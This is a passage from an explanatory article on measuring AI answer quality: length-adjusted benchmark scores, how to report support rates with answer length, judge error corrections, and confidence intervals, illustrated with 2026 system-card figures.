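where L is the average answer length, L0 is a reference length that gets no adjustment, and b is the amount by which the score changes per unit of length. Changing L0 moves every system's score by the same amount, so it can't affect the ranking. Changing b can.

The most widely used example comes from HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations from OpenAI. A grading model checks each answer against a physician-written checklist of what it should include or avoid. The score doesn't measure whether any source supports the answer. Such scores tend to rise with length. In the training experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, longer answers met more of the criteria for what to include, while length had essentially no relationship with the criteria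 that penalise errors or unwanted content.

Under the rule in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), an answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. Longer answers lose 1.47 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every additional 500 characters, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with answers averaging 3,185 characters, so the calculation is as follows.

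1. The answers are 3,185 − 2,000 = 1,185 characters over the reference length.
2. That is 1,185/500 = 2.37 blocks of 500 characters.
3. The penalty is 2.37 × 1.47 = 3.5 points.
4. The adjusted score is 68.2 − 3.5 = 64.7.

OpenAI corrected the HealthBench values in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 22 September after a misconfigured evaluation, according to the card's change log, so earlier copies may show different numbers.

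To estimate the slope, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a linear relationship between length and score. For instance, if a model scored 50 with 1,500-character answers and 53 with 2,500-character answers, its slope would be 1.5 points per 500 characters. The penalty therefore represents what these models typically gain by writing more. Longer answers raise a system's adjusted score if the extra text adds more points than the penalty subtracts, and lower it if the text adds fewer.

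The slope varies a lot between tests. It is 2.99 points per 500 characters on the original HealthBench, 3.92 on its hard subset, and 0.20 on a version where models already score about 95 and have little left to gain. It also varies between models. On clinical-scenario questions, Zhao, Yang and colleagues found a gain of 7.9 points per 1,000 characters for DeepSeek and 4.2 for Qwen. On questions about laboratory reports, the gains were 5.2 for DeepSeek and 5.7 for Qwen. They averaged the four slopes and describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis because they applied a slope from two models to all ten. They also note that the slope reflects changes in content as well as length.

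Their adjustment did not change the ranking on laboratory reports. On clinical scenarios, Kimi-K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place. Doubao led Kimi by 1.1 points before the adjustment and trailed it by 4.9 afterwards, so the two would have changed places even if the adjustment had used Qwen's lower slope.

### When the adjustment changes a ranking

OpenAI's own results include a reversal. These are the scores on the original HealthBench.

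| Model | Raw score | Characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 1,922 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.7 | 1,567 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 1,514 | 55.0 |

OpenAI writes that Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant "on every evaluation", but on this evaluation Luna improved only on the adjusted score. Sol improved on both scores, but two thirds of its 3.6-point gain on the adjusted score comes from shorter answers.

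A larger change occurred in November 2026, when the Korean company Naver compared its medical model KMed-31B with two leading models, all with extended reasoning turned off.

| Model | Hard subset, raw | Hard subset, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |

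Adjusting for length moved KMed-31B from first to last on the hard subset. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The adjustment also cut KMed-31B's gain over its base model from 18.9 points to 6.8.

These reversals are more trustworthy if only a large error in the slope would undo them. We can estimate how large from the gaps between the raw and adjusted scores, which imply each model's average length. KMed-31B falls behind both competitors on the hard subset at any slope above about 1.4 points per 500 characters. The slope used was 3.92, so this result is fairly secure. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Claude Opus 5 at about 1.2 points. The slope used was 1.47, so a slope a fifth lower would restore the original order. The slopes came from OpenAI's models, and the KMed-31B comparison used a different grading model from OpenAI's.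 An error of a fifth is quite possible, since DeepSeek's and Qwen's slopes differed by almost a factor of two on one type of question.

A straight line also becomes implausible for very long answers. At a loss of 3.92 points per 500 characters, answers that met every criterion would score zero once they reached about 14,800 characters.

### Writing to suit the penalty

Developers who know about the length penalty can adjust their systems to it. MDIA, a system by Cruz and Rey-Blanco, passes a medical question through several models that search, reason, write and check. In May 2026, Cruz and Rey-Blanco reported that they had instructed the writing and checking stages to keep answers within 3,000 characters, citing the length penalty. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789.

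| Grader | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 65.9 |

One footnote gives the Gemini change as an increase, but the paper's tables and discussion show a decrease. Both changes are smaller than the standard error of a single score, about 2.3 points.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the GPT-5.4 gain mainly to the smaller penalty. Cutting 1,594 characters reduces it by 4.7 points. If the published scores include the penalty, as this explanation implies, the raw checklist score must have fallen by about 3.6 points for the total to rise by only 1.1. The shorter answers would then have met fewer of the criteria, despite an instruction to "cut verbosity, never content". They argue that the cap preserved the important content, citing a fall from 83 to 80 in the number of answers scoring zero. But an answer that lost only some of its points would not change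 that number.

Shorter answers may still be better for clinicians, even if they miss a few criteria. But the penalty counts every character equally, so it discourages references and patient-specific warnings as much as filler. Cruz and Rey-Blanco suggest excluding references from the count and having clinicians check how quality changes with length. The first suggestion seems particularly sensible for judging source support, because otherwise a system can raise its score by deleting the references a reader needs to check its answer.

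### A length-controlled test of faithfulness

Adjusting for length works in the opposite direction when the score falls as answers get longer, as it did in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (October 2026). GPT-5.1 answered 50 questions under three instructions: answer in one short sentence (concise), answer based on the context (neutral), or answer in detail with supporting facts (verbose). The retrieved text for each question was the same under all three instructions, and a judge scored faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that were supported.

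| Style | Average tokens | Raw faithfulness | Correlation with length within the style | Adjusted faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 | 0.823 | −0.06 | 0.714 |
| Neutral | 62 | 0.862 | −0.06 | 0.791 |
| Verbose | 249 | 0.644 | −0.46 | 0.824 |

The neutral answers had the highest raw score, and the concise ones were well ahead of the verbose ones. After adjustment, longer answers ranked higher, with the verbose ones first and the concise ones last.

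To get the adjusted scores, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* regressed faithfulness on the logarithm of answer length, so that each doubling of length has the same predicted effect. It then subtracted the predicted effect from each score and added back the overall average. The adjusted scores therefore compare the styles at a common length of roughly 85 tokens, which is more than twice as long as the average concise answer and a third as long as the average verbose one.

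The adjustment assumes that faithfulness falls by about 0.11 each time length doubles. With a drop of about 0.07, concise and verbose answers would tie after adjustment, so the reversal requires a fairly strong effect of length. Within the concise and neutral styles, length had almost no relationship with faithfulness, so adjusting with a slope estimated from those answers alone would not change the raw order.

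A second regression in the same appendix uses plain token counts and controls for style and question set. It estimates that the faithfulness score falls by 0.00126 per token, with a standard error of 0.00033. A drop of about 0.00086 per token would produce a tie at equal length, and that is only 1.2 standard errors below the estimate. Even ignoring the uncertainty in the raw scores, the data are not enough to establish that verbose answers would be more faithful at equal length.

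The paper concludes that verbose answers make "more grounded claims per unit of attempted content". The raw scores contradict this, because faithfulness is the share of claims that are supported, and it is lower for verbose answers. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of tokens, the average verbose answer has about five times as many supported claims as the average concise one and more than twelve times as many unsupported ones.

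### When the prompt style determines the length

The faithfulness test had a strong design before the adjustment for length, because it used the same questions and documents for all three styles. The difference in raw scores is therefore a fair estimate of the effect of changing the instruction. That effect includes any change in length, in the choice of facts, and in how readily the model goes beyond the documents, so adjusting for length removes part of what the test is meant to measure.

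Adjusting for length with a regression can also introduce a new error. Suppose verbose answers average 200 tokens and 75% support on easy questions, and 300 tokens and 55% support on hard ones. A regression would show support falling 20 points per 100 extra tokens, even if the difficulty of the questions caused the whole drop. In that case, using this slope to adjust for the length difference between styles would wrongly raise the verbose style's score. OpenAI's method is less prone to this error because it estimates the slope by varying the same models' verbosity. It still can't separate the effect of the extra words from that of the extra content that comes with them.

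Another comparison in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* shows how much the wording of the instruction matters. One prompt asked for a single concise sentence. The other, which the paper calls verbose, asked the model to cite a passage for every claim and to say so if the context was insufficient. This time the verbose style was better supported, with a faithfulness score of 0.774 against 0.613 on one system and similar gaps on two others. Adjusting for length reduced its lead from 0.161 to 0.109, which implies that longer answers scored higher in this sample. The effect of length therefore varies even within one paper, so it can't be removed by subtracting a fixed amount.

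Borisov and colleagues describe a related method for adjusting the choices of judge models, the "length-controlled win rate", which models a judge's preferences using several factors, including length, and then removes the length term. The resulting rankings agree more closely with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers, which is evidence that the adjustment removes some of the judges' bias. But Borisov and colleagues also cite an analysis in which longer answers won mainly because they contained more information, some of which the user may have wanted.

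### Equal length and the answer a user receives

A developer who plans to limit answers to 200 words needs to know which system is better when both write the same amount. The best evidence is a test at about 200 words. Adjusting scores for length takes less work, and it works best when the systems' answers already overlap in length and the slope used for the adjustment comes from similar systems.

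The other question is which system gives its users better answers as it normally runs, and the raw scores at the default length are the right ones for answering it. About 36% of the claims in the verbose answers from the faithfulness test lack support, and the adjusted figure of 0.824 doesn't change that for the people who read them. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers meet slightly fewer of the HealthBench criteria than GPT-5.5 Instant's and are about 350 characters shorter. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the reader values brevity, which the regression can't determine.

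Comparing systems at equal length isn't always sensible. Borisov and colleagues wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as a request for the capital of Australia, and recorded the shortest sufficient answer to each. They measured how many characters 76 models wrote beyond that answer, and the typical excess differed by a factor of ten or more between models. Forcing these answers to the same length, or adjusting their scores for length, would hide the difference that a user notices first.

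## How to report support and length together

Readers can calculate the average number of unsupported sentences per answer from the average answer length and the pooled support rate, but published results often give the rate without the length. A short table can include both, along with the other figures that different readers need.

### A table for two systems

Suppose an evaluator gives the same 100 prompts to two systems, Brief and Detailed. Both answer every prompt, and people check each sentence against the documents its system retrieved.

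| | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 100 |
| Sentences per answer, average | 6 | 20 |
| Shortest, median and longest answer | 4, 6, 8 | 12, 20, 28 |
| Supported sentences per answer | 5.1 | 18.4 |
| Unsupported sentences per answer | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Pooled support rate | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| Average support rate per answer | 85.8% | 92.6% |
| Fully supported answers | 42% | 30% |
| Coverage (ten expected facts per prompt) | 46% | 71% |
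| ROUGE-2 precision against the retrieved documents | 64% | 71% |

The last row identifies the comparison text because ROUGE against a reference answer would measure something else. The evaluator should also state how many prompts each system refused and how the scoring treated refusals and partial support.

Averages can hide a few very bad answers, so it helps to include a table showing how many answers have no unsupported sentences, one, two, or more.

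| Unsupported sentences in the answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 42 | 30 | 24 | 4 |
| Detailed | 30 | 44 | 14 | 12 |

The median answer from either system has one unsupported sentence. Detailed has the higher average because its 12 worst answers contain 88 of its 160 unsupported sentences, with at least six in each. A developer would probably learn more from those 12 answers than from any of the averages.

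An author could fairly summarise the results in two sentences:

On the same 100 prompts, Detailed's answers were about three times as long as Brief's. They had a larger share of supported sentences (92% against 85%) and included more of the expected facts (71% against 46%). But they also contained more unsupported sentences (1.6 per answer against 0.9), and fewer of Detailed's answers were fully supported (30% against 42%), though 100 prompts are too few to be sure of that last difference.

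Here is a misleading summary of the same data:

> Detailed cuts unsupported content by 47% and covers 54% more of the expected facts.

The arithmetic is correct, since the unsupported share fell from 15% to 8%, but most people would take "unsupported content" to mean the amount, which rose by 78%. Reporting only that Detailed makes 78% more unsupported statements would be just as misleading.

### Which figure each reader needs

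For a reader who takes one fact from an answer, the most relevant measure is the average support rate per answer, and Detailed leads by about seven points. Detailed also has higher coverage, so it is more likely to include the fact. However, readers don't pick sentences at random. If a system's dates and amounts are supported less often than its general statements, the average overstates how likely a date is to be supported.

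A reader who relies on the whole answer should look at the share of fully supported answers, where Brief leads by 12 percentage points. More than half of the answers from each system contain at least one unsupported sentence, so neither is good enough to rely on in this way without checking.

Length matters most to someone who must check every sentence. At two minutes per sentence, an average Brief answer takes 12 minutes to check and an average Detailed answer takes 40. That is 2.4 minutes per supported sentence for Brief and 2.2 for Detailed, so the longer answers are slightly more efficient by this measure. But checking takes 2.6 minutes per expected fact in the answer for Brief and 5.6 for Detailed, because much of Detailed's extra text is about other things.

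### When extra text is worth adding

Suppose a supported sentence is worth b to the reader and an unsupported one costs c. Adding k sentences with a marginal support rate of m changes the value of the answer by

k × [mb − (1 − m)c]

This is positive when mb > (1 − m)c, which rearranges to

m > c/(b + c)

If an unsupported sentence does as much harm as a supported one does good, added text improves an answer only when more than 50% of its sentences are supported. If an unsupported sentence does three times as much harm, more than 75% must be supported.

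The GPT-4o biographies discussed earlier can illustrate both a low-stakes and a high-stakes case. Outside evidence confirmed about 94.5% of the claims in the first 100 words and roughly 90% of those in the next 100. These figures measure factual precision, but the rule applies to both confirmed claims and supported sentences.

In the low-stakes case, someone is reading about an actor before watching a film. If a wrong detail does about as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50% and all 500 words are worth including. In the high-stakes case, a lawyer is preparing to question a witness, and a wrong detail does 12 times as much harm as a right one does good. The threshold is then 12/13, or 92.3%, and only the first 100 words meet it. If b is the benefit of a right detail, then for every 100 claims in each part, the first hundred words add 94.5b − 5.5 × 12b, or 28.5b, while the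 second hundred change the total by 89.9b − 10.1 × 12b, or −31.3b. The lawyer would therefore be better off with no biography than with the 200-word one.

The marginal support rate between Brief and Detailed is 13.3/14, or 95%, so the extra text is a net benefit unless an unsupported sentence does more than 19 times as much harm as a supported one does good. Brief's answers, at 85% support, are a net benefit only if that ratio is below about 5.7. Anyone who finds Brief's answers useful on balance should therefore prefer Detailed's.

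Whenever the longer answer has the higher support rate, the marginal rate is also higher than the shorter answer's rate, so the extra text passes any threshold that the shorter answer passes. Under this rule, a larger number of unsupported sentences in the longer answer alone never makes the shorter answer better.

The rule assumes that all supported sentences are equally useful and all unsupported ones equally harmful, which is often wrong. Later sentences tend to be less useful, which lowers b and raises the threshold. Reading also takes time. If that time reduces the value of each sentence by t, the condition becomes m > (c + t)/(b + c), and padding can fail it even when fully supported. The rule also doesn't apply if one unsupported sentence ruins the whole answer, as it might in a court filing. The share of fully supported answers is then a better guide.

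Some tests of factual accuracy have values of b and c built into the score. One is AA-Omniscience, a set of questions that models answer from memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes results on this test. A correct answer scores 1, an incorrect answer −1 and an abstention 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

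Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's. On these figures, slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were correct, although the difference in scores is within the margin of error. A heavier penalty for wrong answers would have widened the difference.

### Errors by the judge

So far we have assumed that the checkers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that an automatic judge wrongly flags 5% of supported sentences. A fully supported 20-sentence answer then gets one false flag on average. If the judge's errors are independent, that answer has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of passing with no flags, while a fully supported six-sentence answer has a 74% chance. If the errors cluster, perhaps because the judge often misreads tables, the average number of false flags stays the same but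 more of the fully supported answers pass.

Judges also miss unsupported sentences. Let α be the share of supported sentences that the judge flags and β the share of unsupported ones that it passes. A true support rate of p then gives a measured rate of

p′ = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

The next table shows how the measured figures for Brief and Detailed would differ from the true ones if α were 5%, β were 10% and errors were independent. Each cell gives the true figure first, then the measured one.

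| | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled support rate | 85.0%, 82.3% | 92.0%, 88.2% |
| Unsupported sentences per answer | 0.90, 1.07 | 1.60, 2.36 |
| Fully supported answers | 42%, 34% | 30%, 15% |

The judge has the same error rates for both systems, but its errors still distort the comparison. The gap in support rates shrinks from 7 points to 6, while the gap in unsupported sentences nearly doubles, from 0.7 per answer to 1.3. Detailed's count of fully supported answers falls by half because longer answers contain more sentences that the judge can wrongly mark as unsupported.

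To correct for this, the evaluator needs a sample that people have checked without seeing the judge's verdicts. It should include sentences that the judge passed as well as ones it flagged, from both systems and from answers of different lengths. With α and β estimated from the sample, the true rate is

p = (p′ − β)/(1 − α − β)

For Detailed, this gives (0.882 − 0.10)/0.85, or 92%. The share of fully supported answers has no equally simple correction, because it also depends on how the errors cluster.

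The sample used to estimate α has to be fairly large. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 200 supported sentences, each from a different answer, the 95% confidence interval for α is about 3% to 9%. In a fully supported 20-sentence answer, the judge would then wrongly flag about 0.5 to 1.8 sentences on average. This range is wider than the true difference of 0.7 unsupported sentences between the two systems.

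It takes less work to have people check only the flagged sentences. The judge would flag about 107 of Brief's sentences and 236 of Detailed's, so people would read about 340 instead of 2,600. Removing the false alarms leaves 0.81 unsupported sentences per answer for Brief and 1.44 for Detailed. Both figures are 10% too low because the judge missed some unsupported sentences, but their ratio is right if the judge misses the same share for both systems.

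The report should also name the judge. Anthropic's card includes results on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks with expert-written checklists that cover factual accuracy and citation quality, among other things. The benchmark originally used Gemini 3 Pro as its main judge, but that model was no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the choice of judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems, and that its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. It graded each response five times and averaged the results, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove consistent bias in the judge.

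### Confidence intervals

Unsupported sentences cluster in the answers to some prompts, so a confidence interval for the support rate has to account for this clustering. Treating Detailed's 2,000 sentences as independent would make the interval too narrow.

The usual solution is to resample whole prompts, a version of a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts will come up more than once and others not at all.
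2. Take both systems' complete answers to the drawn prompts and recalculate every figure in the table.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each figure is its confidence interval.

For the pooled rate, a formula gives nearly the same result. If answer i has n_i sentences, of which u_i are unsupported, q is the pooled unsupported share and N is the total number of sentences, then

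standard error ≈ (1/N) × √[ sum over i of (u_i − q × n_i)² ]

For Detailed, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if the sentences are treated as independent. The 95% interval is therefore about 90% to 94% instead of 91% to 93%, and the 2,000 sentences provide about as much information as 630 independent ones. For Brief, the two methods give nearly the same result because its unsupported sentences are spread more evenly.

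The following intervals for the differences between the two systems assume that one system's performance on a prompt is unrelated to the other's.

| Detailed compared with Brief | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled support rate | +7.0 points | +3.6 to +10.4 |
| Unsupported sentences per answer | +0.7 | +0.2 to +1.2 |
| Fully supported answers | −12 points | −25 to +1 |

With 100 prompts, the evaluator can be fairly confident that Detailed has both a higher support rate and more unsupported sentences. The difference in fully supported answers could still be due to chance, because each answer contributes only a yes or a no. A prompt that is hard for one system is often hard for the other. Resampling the two systems' answers together, as in step 2, accounts for this and usually gives narrower intervals.

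An evaluator who can check only 1,000 sentences will generally estimate the support rate more precisely by checking five random sentences in each of 200 answers than by checking all 20 sentences in each of 50. To calculate the pooled rate, the evaluator then has to weight each answer's result by the answer's length. But the evaluator can't determine how many answers are fully supported by checking only part of each one.

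Anthropic bases some of its intervals on the same principle. Its card covers ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild 200 existing programs and more than 247,000 hidden tests check the results. Anthropic compared single agents with teams on 166 of these tasks and calculated the intervals from the variation between tasks. The tests within one task are related, much like the sentences in one answer.

Resampling works badly when the thing being counted is very rare. In its card for the GPT-5.6 models released in July 2026, OpenAI warns that some results in a test of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour rested on only two to five cases, and that the bootstrap error bars could be misleadingly small if the monitor detected none of them. The same would happen if all 50 answers in a support test were fully supported. Every resample would also be fully supported, so the interval would run from 100%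 to 100%. Yet a system that gives fully supported answers about 94% of the time would still produce 50 in a row about 5% of the time.

### What developers report in 2026

Recent system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, vary in how they report errors. The figures in this table measure factual errors, not whether a source supports the claims.

| Model | Prompts | Figures for errors |
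|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Typical ChatGPT conversations | Share of claims, share of answers with a major error, correct claims per answer |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Conversations in which users had flagged an error | Share of answers with any error, share repeating the flagged error |
| GPT-5.6 (August 2026) | Three difficult sets | Share of claims, share of answers with any error |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Conversations in which users had flagged an error | Share of answers with any error, share repeating the flagged error |
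| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Questions to answer from memory | Correct, incorrect and abstained |

OpenAI's August 2026 card, *GPT-5.6*, covers prompts that call for many facts, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access looked for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's "factual error rates" were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

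The size of such a reduction can depend on whether it is measured in the share of incorrect claims or the share of answers with an error. Suppose every answer has 20 claims with independent errors, and the share of incorrect claims falls by 60%, from 10% to 4%. The share of answers with an error then falls from 88% to 56%, a reduction of 36%. If every answer has two claims instead, that share falls from 19% to 8%, a reduction of nearly 60%.

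Even together, the two rates give only a rough estimate of the number of claims per answer. For Detailed, 8% of sentences are unsupported and 70% of answers contain at least one. If errors were independent, these rates would imply about 14 sentences per answer, but the actual average is 20. The GPT-5 chart avoided this problem by also showing the number of correct claims per answer. OpenAI already prints the average answer length beside every HealthBench score, including in the GPT-6 Astra card, and could also print it beside hallucination rates.

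The GPT-6 Astra card uses only conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors in these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use because the cases are difficult.

This selection can also favour a new model. Suppose two models each get 10% of prompts wrong, independently, and the test consists only of prompts that the first model got wrong. The second model will get 10% of them wrong, although it is no more accurate overall. The problem is smaller if the flagged answers came from a model that isn't part of the comparison.

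The second figure in the card, the share of answers that repeat the flagged error, is less sensitive to length than the share with any error, because only one specific mistake counts, however many claims an answer makes. A longer answer might still be more likely to bring up the subject of that mistake, and a very short one could avoid the mistake by leaving the subject out.

OpenAI seems to have kept this kind of test after September. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, each list a single heading under hallucinations, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users".
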